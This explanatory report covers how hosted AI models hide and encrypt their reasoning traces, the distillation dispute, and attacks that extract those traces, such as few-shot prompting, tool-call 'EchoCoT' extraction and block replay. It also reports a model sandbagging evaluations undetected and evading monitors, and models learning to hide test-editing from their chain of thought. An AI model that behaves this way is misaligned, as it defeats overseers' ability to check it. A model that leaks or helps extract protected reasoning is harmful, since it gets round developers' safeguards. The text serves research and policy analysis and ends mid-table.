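# Extracting the hidden reasoning of deployed AI models: prompting, session replay and defences

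## How hidden reasoning is produced, stored and sent back

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it writes the reply that the user reads. In the chain of thought, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and abandons what fails. This helps because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The model can therefore build on earlier steps and correct mistakes before it answers.

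The reasoning is often longer than the answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In Google's guide *Gemini thinking*, a sample response to a 62-token logic puzzle uses 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer.

The user does not see those 297 tokens. The user receives the answer, a count of the tokens used, and in some products a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version of the reasoning trace (the chain of thought from that one response). Programs that use the model through an application programming interface (API) often also receive an encrypted reasoning block, which contains the whole trace as unreadable text. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens. Google bases its price on the full trace, even though its API returns only the summary of that trace in readable form.

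### How hiding became standard

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding a model's reasoning on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version of its reasoning model o1 and announced that users would not see the raw chain of thought. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% on average, against 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training.

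OpenAI justified hiding the chain of thought partly on oversight grounds. A developer who can read a model's chain of thought might catch, for example, signs that the model is manipulating a user. That works only if training has not taught the model to keep the text presentable, and OpenAI did not want to show the public such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without saying how much each reason mattered. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages and offered partial substitutes: a summary written by a model, and training that taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. On the same page, OpenAI published samples it had picked of o1-preview's chain of thought on several hard problems.

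The competitive worry is largely about distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce text similar to the responses. This works with answers alone, but a student trained on reasoning traces can also learn to imitate the teacher's working, including its false starts and checks. Developers commonly use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is over outsiders who distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's 2024 announcement did not use the word "distillation", but its current guide cites it as the reason the API discards some of the reasoning that clients send back.

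Anthropic, by contrast, at first returned its model's full thinking as plain text. It did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which offers Claude to its own customers. With the Claude 4 models, later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the full text with a summary and an encrypted trace. The response format barely changed. Thinking blocks already had a "signature" field, which an earlier version of Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* described as a cryptographic token verifying that Claude generated the block. From Claude 4 on, this field also carried the encrypted trace, which would explain why signatures became much longer at that point.

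Anthropic then showed even less of the reasoning. Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of a summary were detailed, which helped developers improve their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, summarises from the first token. Since Opus 4.7, the API has left out the summary unless the client asks for it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide, no setting returns the raw chain of thought.

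Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and read everything it generates, so its reasoning is not hidden. OpenAI has released such a model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host the model can process its reasoning, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer access to the raw chain of thought "for the time being".

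By late 2026 the hosted services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work in much the same way under different names. Anthropic puts the encrypted trace in the signature field of each thinking block. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives that summary. OpenAI calls its field "encrypted_content" and includes it whenever the customer has told OpenAI not to store the conversation. Summaries are again optional, and some customers must verify their organisation to get them from the newest models. Google attaches a signature to every "thought step", even when the model has hardly reasoned. Its summaries are off by default and can be missing for simple requests even when they are on. Users cannot check how much of the trace a summary preserves.

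### One conversation, request by request

A developer can store a conversation on its own server or leave that to the client, the program that calls the API. With a stateless API, the server keeps no memory of the conversation after it responds, so the client resends the history with each new request.

Tools multiply the number of requests. A tool is a function, such as a flight lookup, that the model can ask the client to run. The model stops in the middle of its work, the client runs the function and sends the result, and the model continues. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, a user asks the model to check flight AA100 and, if the flight is late, to book a taxi for two hours before it leaves. Suppose that the user then asks a second question, such as how to explain the delay to a colleague. The two turns take four requests:

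| Request | The client sends | The server returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question and a description of the two tools | A call to the flight tool, with block A |
| 2 | Everything in request 1, the flight call with block A, and the tool's result: delayed, departing at 12 PM | A call to the taxi tool for 10 AM, with block B |
| 3 | Everything in request 2, the taxi call with block B, and the tool's result: success | The written answer, with block C |
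| 4 | Everything in request 3, the answer with block C, and the second question | The second answer, with block D |

When the model called the flight tool, it had presumably already worked out what to do with each possible result. Those plans exist only in the trace, which the server has not kept. When the client returns block A in request 2, the server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the model's input, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the blocks as preserving the model's reasoning state. The server does not use the readable part of the block to restore the reasoning. If a client fills in a Claude block's empty summary field before returning it, Anthropic's server ignores the added text and uses the decrypted trace.

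The client builds up a transcript that it can read except for the reasoning blocks, and some clients save this transcript to disk. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes a user of Anthropic's coding agent opening its session logs to inspect the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The user's computer held a complete encrypted copy of the reasoning but not the key to decrypt it.

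The rules for returning blocks differ in strictness. With Gemini 3 models, Google rejects a request if a tool call in the current turn lacks its block, so dropping block A from request 2 would cause an error. Omitting block C from request 4 would not, but the next answer might be worse. Anthropic also requires the blocks during a tool call and recommends returning them afterwards. A client may not edit or reorder the blocks in the latest assistant message, or return only some of them. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* warns that even a program that tidies up the message before sending it back can trigger an error.

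A request can also include a block whose contents the model never reads. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 used reasoning only from the current turn, so in request 4 the server would have left the traces in blocks A, B and C out of the model's input. GPT-5.6 includes reasoning from earlier turns by default. Anthropic made the same change for its Opus models with Opus 4.5, and on earlier Opus models the server removes old blocks automatically. Retained reasoning takes up space in the context window (the limited amount of text that a model can process at once), and the customer pays for it again as input.

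### Why the trace goes to the client at all

OpenAI and Google both offer to store conversations on their servers, which is simpler for the client. The client sends the identifier of the previous response, and the server looks up the conversation together with its reasoning. Google keeps these conversations for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier, according to API Evangelist (2026), a commentator on APIs. The same commentator sees a drawback, because the more a customer's software relies on history that Google holds, rather than on a transcript the customer holds and owns, the more it depends on Google's interface as well as on the model.

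Some customers cannot let the provider store anything. OpenAI offers such organisations Zero Data Retention, under which its API automatically returns encrypted reasoning. The client sends this back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning although OpenAI keeps no copy of the conversation. Storage costs are another reason for this design, even where privacy is no concern. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes avoiding server-side storage as one of its main purposes.

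A developer could avoid storing or encrypting the trace by discarding it after each response, but the model would then have to reconstruct its reasoning after every tool call. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* advises against this and says that giving the model access to its earlier reasoning produces the most capable behaviour at the lowest cost.

Portable blocks also allow a conversation to move between models. A customer may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the task gets hard, or a provider may redirect a request after a safety classifier (a program that screens requests) rejects it. If the second model can read the first one's blocks, the earlier reasoning carries over. Panfilov and colleagues infer that developers made the blocks portable partly for this purpose. They note that developers could have restricted decryption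 to one conversation and one model, but mostly chose a simpler, less restrictive design.

The current rules are tighter, and they often let reasoning pass between models in only one direction. OpenAI lets a model read reasoning from a less capable model in the same family, but drops the reasoning when a conversation moves to a weaker model or a different family. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 on some platforms, but Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.2. Google tells clients to resend the old model's blocks after any switch, and its servers determine which ones are compatible.

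### What the encryption protects

A client that receives the trace could read it, which would defeat the purpose of hiding it. The client could also rewrite the trace to feed the model thoughts it never produced, a way of steering the model that ordinary messages do not offer. Authenticated encryption addresses both problems, and everything outsiders have observed about the blocks suggests that the developers use some form of it.

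The server holds a secret key, which is in effect a long random number. To seal a trace, it combines the trace with the key and with a nonce, a number that it should use only once under that key. The nonce ensures that two identical traces do not produce identical output. One result of the calculation is the ciphertext, the scrambled form of the trace. The other is an authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The tag can also cover associated data, which is information that the server does not encrypt but on which the check depends. Writing $K$ for the key, $N$ for the nonce, $A$ for the associated data, $P$ for the readable trace, $C$ for the ciphertext and $T$ for the tag:

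$$\mathrm{Seal}(K, N, A, P) = (C, T)$$

$$\mathrm{Open}(K, N, A, C, T) = P \ \text{ or an error}$$

Without $K$, the ciphertext reveals practically nothing about the trace except its approximate length. If anyone changes a single bit of $N$, $A$, $C$ or $T$, the tag check fails and the server gets an error instead of the trace.

Panfilov and colleagues note that none of the developers had published a detailed description of its cryptography by July 2026, so outsiders' knowledge of it comes from experiments. The researchers describe each block as an envelope with a header, a nonce, a tag and the ciphertext. Depending on the developer, the header can include the model's name, the block type, a version number and a key identifier.

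Much of this account comes from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who probed the blocks over a weekend and described the results in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Green found that the length of the random-looking part of a block varied with the amount of reasoning, and that altering any of that part made the API return an error. OpenAI's blocks seemed to follow Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens, though Green labelled this partly a guess. A developer's sample in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* supports the guess, because it begins with the same characters as a Fernet token.

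Anthropic's format was more elaborate. Its several opaque fields authenticate one another, so moving a field from one block into another also fails. Despite the name, Green found no digital signature in the "signature" field. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who produced a message, whereas only a holder of the secret key can check an authentication tag. The nonces appeared to be 12 bytes (96 bits) long, which is typical of two widely used encryption schemes, and Cryptography Engineering called them probably a bit too short. The concern is that a nonce could repeat, because reusing one under the same key can undo much of the protection. If the server draws nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among $n$ blocks is roughly $n^2/2^{97}$, or about six in a million after a trillion blocks. That chance is small, but it keeps growing if a busy service rarely changes its key.

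A weakness that matters far more in practice is that someone can copy a block, unaltered, into another conversation and it will still open, with no need to break the cipher. A valid tag proves that a holder of the key sealed this trace together with this associated data, but not who is presenting the block or in which conversation. Rejecting previously seen blocks would not help, because a stateless server keeps no list of them and honest clients send the same block repeatedly. In the taxi example, block A arrives with requests 2, 3 and 4.

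Associated data can prevent this. When the server seals the trace, it can include in $A$ the customer's account, the model's name and a fingerprint of all the preceding messages. When the block returns, the server recomputes $A$ from the request that contains it. If the account, model or preceding messages are different, the new $A$ won't match the original, the tag check will fail, and the block can't be used. The server doesn't have to store $A$ or show it to the client.

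In the first half of 2026 the developers were not doing this, or not effectively. Green found that both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks from other sessions and even other accounts, and concluded that each was probably using one global key for all customers' reasoning. A shared key makes such reuse possible but not inevitable, because associated data can still tie a block to its conversation. On their newest models, both companies now check whether the messages before a block have changed since the model produced it.

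## Why developers treat extraction as misuse

OpenAI treats any attempt to read a model's hidden reasoning as misuse, and its usage policies have explicitly banned such attempts since 20 November 2026. It takes this position even though moving a sealed block of reasoning from one conversation to another does not require breaking its encryption, and the person who moves it has often paid for the reasoning inside. Developers defend the position on three independent grounds. First, competitors can train on the traces. Second, a model trained on them may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Third, developers deliberately leave hidden reasoning unpolished, so it may contain things that the model kept out of its answer.

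### Traces as training data

According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November 2026, reasoning traces are especially valuable for training another model because they contain information that answers leave out. If a customer asks a model to find the bug in a program, the answer names the faulty line and gives a fix. The trace might also show where the model looked first, which test ruled out each place, and what clue led to the right line, so only the trace gives the model being trained an example of how to look for a bug.

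The value depends on what the student's developer does next. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a US think tank, describes two techniques that usually follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A model learns little from practising on problems it never solves. Good examples during fine-tuning can therefore also help with reinforcement learning, because the student starts out able to solve more of the practice problems.

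According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), copying also takes a competitor a fraction of the time and money that independent development would. CNAS adds that the copied model's developer supplies the computing power that generates the training data, which matters to Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips.

Hiding the trace blocks only some kinds of distillation. A competitor can also use a stronger model to invent practice tasks, remove errors from existing training data, or grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. CNAS counts all three as distillation, and none requires the stronger model's hidden reasoning.

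Nobody outside the competing companies knows how much they gain from distillation. A direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that doing this at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS relies instead on circumstantial evidence, arguing that well-funded companies in a fierce market would not keep distilling if it did not help them. That is a reasonable inference about what the companies expect, but it does not establish how large the benefit is or how much of it comes from hidden traces.

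Zhu Wenjia works on post-training at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company that competes with the American developers. In December 2026, Zhu said that a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data would quickly make a model much more capable, according to *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. ByteDance still decided against distillation, because the improvement would hide whether the team's own earlier training work was any good and because Zhu expected distillation to lose value as models' thinking became harder to read. Zhu agrees with the American developers that distillation works, at least in the short run, but doubts that a company can build a lead on it.

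### Capability without safeguards

The safety argument does not depend on who makes money. It would apply equally to a student that its developer gave away for nothing.

A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests and runs separate classifiers that check what goes in and comes out. A competitor who collects responses to permitted requests gets many examples of the model's skill and few, if any, of its refusals. The competitor also doesn't get the classifiers, which stay on the original developer's servers. Anthropic concludes that a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if its developer releases it for anyone to download. The Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies share information on such threats, also warns that copying a model's core capabilities without its safety measures raises the risk of misuse.

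OpenAI is most concerned about computer security, where finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, places the model at the Critical level of cyber capability on the company's own risk scale. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

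Distillation creates a risk that the student model will lack its teacher's safeguards, but a competitor could build its own, so the danger depends on what the student's developer does afterwards. The argument is also incomplete as a reason for hiding reasoning in particular, because answers transfer skills too, and every customer can read them. Encrypting the trace makes people safer only if exact traces pass on more dangerous skill than the visible output already does.

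### OpenAI's test of what exact traces add

OpenAI tested this in an internal study described in its November 2026 post. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. The teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, calls it an "Astra-class" model. One student trained on what a user would normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's tool interactions. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces.

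OpenAI tested both students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browser components. It ran the tests after supervised fine-tuning and again after a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results. The students had trained on permitted work, so their scores indicate how far skills from that work carry over to attacks.

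OpenAI also varied the inference budget, a limit on how much text the student could generate while working on a task. 日本時事新聞 took these scores from OpenAI's charts for the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count:

| Benchmark | Stage of training | User-visible outputs | Exact traces | Advantage of exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After supervised fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
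| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

With this much room to work, the student with exact traces led on both benchmarks at both stages. Reinforcement learning widened its lead on ExploitBench but narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro.

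At small budgets, the student trained only on visible outputs did better after reinforcement learning. With about 16,000 tokens, it scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, against 13.6% for the student trained on exact traces. News reports differ on how large the budget had to be for exact traces to do better. According to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, they kept their advantage after reinforcement learning only at the maximum budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", which could mean more than one. The largest budget is therefore the only one at which all three reports agree that exact traces had the advantage after reinforcement learning.

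The reversal may occur because a student that imitates full traces learns to work at length and runs out of room when the budget is small, but the scores alone cannot confirm this. The reversal is not very reassuring. Someone who wants to break into a valuable system can pay for a long attempt, so the largest budget is probably the most relevant to serious misuse.

The same figures show that reinforcement learning mattered more than access to the traces. After reinforcement learning, the student with visible outputs scored higher on both benchmarks than the student with exact traces had scored before it. The visible-output student's score on SEC-bench Pro rose from 1.5% to 30.6%, so a competitor can make large gains without ever seeing a hidden trace.

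OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, and said it would continue testing with other students and training methods. Those tests matter because the published result rests on one starting model. Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures how much exact traces add to distillation but not the overall effect of distillation.

Two months earlier, the academic researchers Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that defences are usually tested too early, straight after the student has imitated the teacher, whereas a real competitor would go on to reinforcement learning. When they included that step, simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as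 more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. Panfilov, who also led the work on stealing traces by replay, does not doubt that extraction is possible.

The two findings may be compatible. Javaheri and colleagues measured reasoning ability. OpenAI measured offensive security skill and found a clear advantage only when the student could work for a long time. OpenAI's baseline student also learned from summaries, whereas a determined competitor might first use the visible material to reconstruct an approximate trace. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence to fail if it leaves enough visible for such a reconstruction. If they are right, OpenAI's comparison overstates how well encryption works against a capable competitor.

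### Why developers leave the reasoning unpolished

The remaining argument concerns what a trace contains, which depends partly on how the model was trained. Suppose a developer scores a coding model on its chain of thought as well as its results. In some attempts, the model writes that it cannot fix the bug and will edit the test so that the broken program passes, and the developer penalises every attempt that contains such a passage. The model can then raise its score just as much by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought as by not cheating. If leaving out the plan is easier to learn, the developer ends up with a model that still cheats and a trace that no longer shows it.

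Milder corrections, such as training the reasoning to sound polite or to avoid forbidden subjects, carry the same risk. They still reward the model for how its reasoning looks, which makes the trace less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. A developer that relies on the chain of thought for oversight therefore has reason to leave it uncorrected, even where it is offensive or mistaken.

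Hiding a model's reasoning makes it easier for developers to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. If every customer could read it, they would complain about each embarrassing passage, and the easiest remedy would be to train the model not to write such passages.

OpenAI still depends on this kind of oversight. In the *Safety overview*, it called preserving its ability to monitor the chain of thought a core goal of its research, and said it monitors the full chains of thought of Astra and similar models inside the company. It also reported that the method had become less dependable. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evades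 OpenAI's monitors during assigned sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. The case for leaving reasoning unpolished depends on the link between that reasoning and the model's behaviour, which has weakened according to OpenAI's evidence.

An unpolished trace can be dangerous if an outsider gets hold of it. It may contain part of a dangerous procedure that the model recalled while reasoning its way to a refusal, even though the user sees only the refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, notes that extraction can reveal information withheld from the final answer. A single trace could be enough to expose such material, whereas distillation requires a large collection of them.

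The same property worries OpenAI when a competitor collects traces in bulk. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports the company's objection that another model could be trained on extracted reasoning without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the output users see.

### What the terms forbid, and what the law may add

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on the same day that the company published its study. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) sets out the new restrictions, which cover all four kinds of distillation in the CNAS report:

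| What a competitor might want | What OpenAI now forbids |
|---|---|
| New training material | Using its models to create training data, tasks or environments for reinforcement learning |
| A grader | Using them to supply labels, scores, rankings or corrections for training an alternative model |
| Cleaner data | Using them to select or filter training data for the same purpose |
| Hidden reasoning | Getting at "protected reasoning" by reverse engineering or by circumventing safeguards |

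The rules apply to anyone who does this themselves, pays someone else to do it, or does it for someone else without training a model themselves. Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need prior approval, but ordinary apps that use a model for one of their own features do not. The penalty in the policy's preamble is modest: breaking the rules "may mean you lose access to our systems".

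Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February 2026 violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, which is different from theft or hacking. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. OpenAI can close a customer's account or sue the customer, but it has no contract with a stranger who later obtains extracted traces from that customer.

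A claim for theft of trade secrets could reach further. Under the main US federal statute, the information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Encryption and filters help show that a developer took such steps. The developer must also show that the defendant used improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A person who persuades a model to write out its reasoning could call that reverse engineering. The developer could respond by pointing to any false account details and to the contract that prohibited the attempt.

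Whether extraction is unlawful access is a separate question. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone with permission to use a computer breaks the federal hacking statute by entering parts of it that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. A developer might argue that the hidden trace is off limits. But OpenAI reported no broken encryption, hacked database or intrusion into users' saved chats in the campaign it disrupted. The operators sent requests to a service that accepted them. The case would look stronger against someone who returned under a false name after a ban.

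The terms used in public debate blur these differences. CNAS counts bypassing either a technical or a "contractual" control as unauthorised access. It reserves "adversarial distillation" for work that benefits developers in, or directed by, a foreign adversary. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help build another model. An American start-up that secretly copied Claude would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

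The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before Congress, would direct the US government to identify and punish foreign groups that extract model capabilities. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026, and OpenAI has said it supports legislation of this kind. Sanctions could affect foreign companies that have little to fear from a closed account or an American lawsuit.

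### The case against treating it as misuse

No developer claims that distillation is wrong in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method. CNAS points out that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build Olmo 3, an open-weight model. But the companies that grant or refuse permission also stand to lose from competition.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the restrictions in an August 2026 essay. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and argued that the United States would not lead in AI if it restricted itself in this way (Fortune, 2026). The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes the essay as calling distillation an important principle of how open-source AI works. Critics found the message self-serving, though one of them,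 Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important.

Zuckerberg's principle applies much more clearly to a model's answers, which anyone with an account can observe, than to an encrypted trace that a customer can read only by getting a model to disclose it. One could therefore defend training on answers and still object to extraction. Developers object to both, and OpenAI's terms forbid unauthorised training even on the visible answers. Developers say that such copying lets competitors take the results of expensive work and pass on dangerous capabilities without the original protections.

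In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) raises a separate customer complaint, that people pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing during a long task. O'Shei concedes that the chain of thought is not always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so someone reading it can stop the agent before it does damage.

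Paying for access does not entitle customers to read the raw trace, because the terms exclude it. The objection that customers lose oversight is harder to answer. Like OpenAI, O’Shei wants the trace because it can show a problem before the model acts. OpenAI offers summaries, and with GPT-6 Astra it began monitoring all external use involving tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. This gives customers some protection, but they have to trust OpenAI to notice problems. A monitor designed to detect sabotage or deception may also miss an agent that has misunderstood what a customer wanted.

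Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the public had good reason to care about national competitiveness, but that solving distillation was ultimately "a technical question". According to Semafor, OpenAI already uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Detecting distillation is hard because businesses routinely score responses to check a product's quality and generate synthetic data to test their software. A developer has to distinguish these businesses from competitors who send similar requests for a different purpose. OpenAI has also lobbied for government action, as has Anthropic, which says that no company can solve the problem alone.

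## Prompting a model to write out its own reasoning

The simplest way to extract hidden reasoning is to ask the model for it. The reasoning trace is in the model's context while it writes the answer, so it could copy the trace into the answer, where the user can read it. This attack requires only an ordinary account.

Developers have discouraged such requests from the start. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed some users who had asked o1 about its reasoning, telling them to stop or risk losing access, according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. One prompt engineer got a warning for telling the model not to mention its "reasoning trace", which suggests that OpenAI was scanning prompts for particular phrases. Developers now also train models to refuse. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 will not transcribe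 its hidden reasoning on request, so some attackers pass the encrypted trace to a weaker model instead.

Three papers from June to September 2026 describe less direct requests that did produce text resembling reasoning, but it is much harder to establish whether that text is the model's actual hidden reasoning.

### Real traces, new traces and invented explanations

Suppose a user asks a model for the chance of drawing a pink tie from a box of 5 black, 7 gold and 8 pink ties. The model writes a hidden reasoning trace and answers 2/5. This trace, produced by an ordinary customer's request, is the real trace.

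An attacker has to add something to the request, so the model reasons about a different input. It might count something twice, or spend a paragraph on whether to comply. The hidden trace from that run is genuine reasoning, because the model used it to reach the answer. But the attack produced that trace, so even a perfect copy doesn't show the attacker the trace from the original request.

After reaching the answer 2/5, the model could also invent a plausible derivation that it never used, including hesitations and corrections. The derivation may be correct, and another model may learn from it, but it reveals little about how the first model reached its answer.

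Nobody can reliably tell these apart by reading the output. Researchers therefore start with models whose traces they can record, hide the traces from a simulated attacker, and compare them with the text the attacker extracts.

### Teaching by example

In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read replies. The developer hides the reasoning trace and instructs the model to keep its reasoning in that trace. The attacker's prompt opens with a few solved problems in which the reasoning appears in the visible reply, laid out like the output of a computer program. The model tends to continue the pattern on the next problem. The attacker runs a second model to write the sample reasoning, so no stolen traces are needed.

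Lu and colleagues suspect that the attack works because models learn to hide their reasoning mainly from training on ordinary conversation, whereas training on code teaches them to reproduce files and program output faithfully. When they removed the code-like layout, the attack weakened but still did far better than a plain request, so the layout is only part of the explanation.

They measured copying with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On 500 questions, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B scored as follows:

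| Texts compared | Plain request to repeat the reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed text and the internal trace from the same run | 0.132 | 0.482 |
| Exposed text and the normal trace | 0.162 | 0.288 |
| Internal trace under attack and the normal trace | 0.379 | 0.263 |

The attack made the visible text much more like the model's internal trace, but it also made that trace less like the normal one. The difference is clearer in Qwen3.6-27B, whose exposed text had an overlap of 0.621 with its internal trace under attack but only 0.158 with its normal trace. Lu and colleagues call this model essentially immune. It copied its internal trace about as faithfully as Qwen3-14B did in the same test, but the reasoning in that trace differed from its normal reasoning.

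*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline for these scores. Pairs of traces that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote independently for the same maths problem scored 0.198 on average. Compared with that, 0.482 looks like real copying, while the scores for gpt-oss-20b (0.255) and the largest Qwen3 model (0.188) look more like second attempts at the same problem.

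A further test by Lu and colleagues casts doubt on the attack's results even for Qwen3-14B. They ran the attack several times on each question and checked whether each exposed text was closest to the internal trace from its own run. If the text were a copy, it should match that trace far better than the others. The average overlap was 0.197 with the trace from the same run and 0.181 with traces from other runs, and the same-run trace was the closest match only about a third of the time. In another experiment in the paper, the same-run overlap for this model was 0.730, and the paper does not explain the difference. The evidence that this attack copies a particular hidden trace is therefore mixed.

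The exposed text was still useful. Lu and colleagues collected responses to 10,000 questions and trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different parts of those responses. The student's scores below are percentages, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. JEEBench draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Training material | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | JEEBench maths | LiveCodeBench |
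|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Answers only | 25.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning summaries | 69.3 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| Exposed traces with correct answers | 75.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Internal traces | 70.3 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 14.7 |

The exposed traces matched or beat the internal ones on every benchmark except JEEBench, where the internal traces did far better. Discarding wrong answers improved the student's MATH500 score, which was 72.4% without that filter. Bare answers are a weak baseline for the paper's claim that exposed traces are about twice as good as answers alone. Training on bare answers cut the student's MATH500 score from 71.0% to 25.5%, presumably because the student learned to skip the working, so almost any worked solution would have looked good by comparison.

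### A second exit through tool calls

In the taxi example, the model's trace returned to its input after each tool call. The model also writes the tool's inputs, which the client must be able to read. For the taxi, these are little more than a pickup time, but the client defines the tools and can define one that accepts any amount of text.

*EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives the model a tool for recording its reasoning and asks it to use the tool after solving a problem. The first record was usually a short, tidy account, and no first record was close enough to the hidden trace to count as a success. However, the attacker also writes the tool's reply and can use it to press for a fuller version while the model still has the trace, and the attack began to succeed with the second call.

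The attacker can't see the trace, but the API's count of reasoning tokens and any summary give clues about it. Qu and colleagues had another language model use these clues to improve the attack on 540 practice questions. They then settled on the wording for each target model and tested it on new questions.

An extraction counted as successful if its length was within 10% of the hidden trace's and at least 90% of the trace's tokens appeared in exactly matching stretches. The target was the trace the model wrote when given both the question and the tool request, so it was a new trace in the sense above. The model's final answers agreed with its normal answers in 84% to 93% of cases, which suggests that the request did not change the reasoning much.

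Qu and colleagues tested three Chinese models whose traces they could read. The first column of results comes from 360 unused questions in OpenThoughts, which also supplied the practice questions. The other columns come from datasets not used in the tuning, with 100 questions from each.

| Model | OpenThoughts | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
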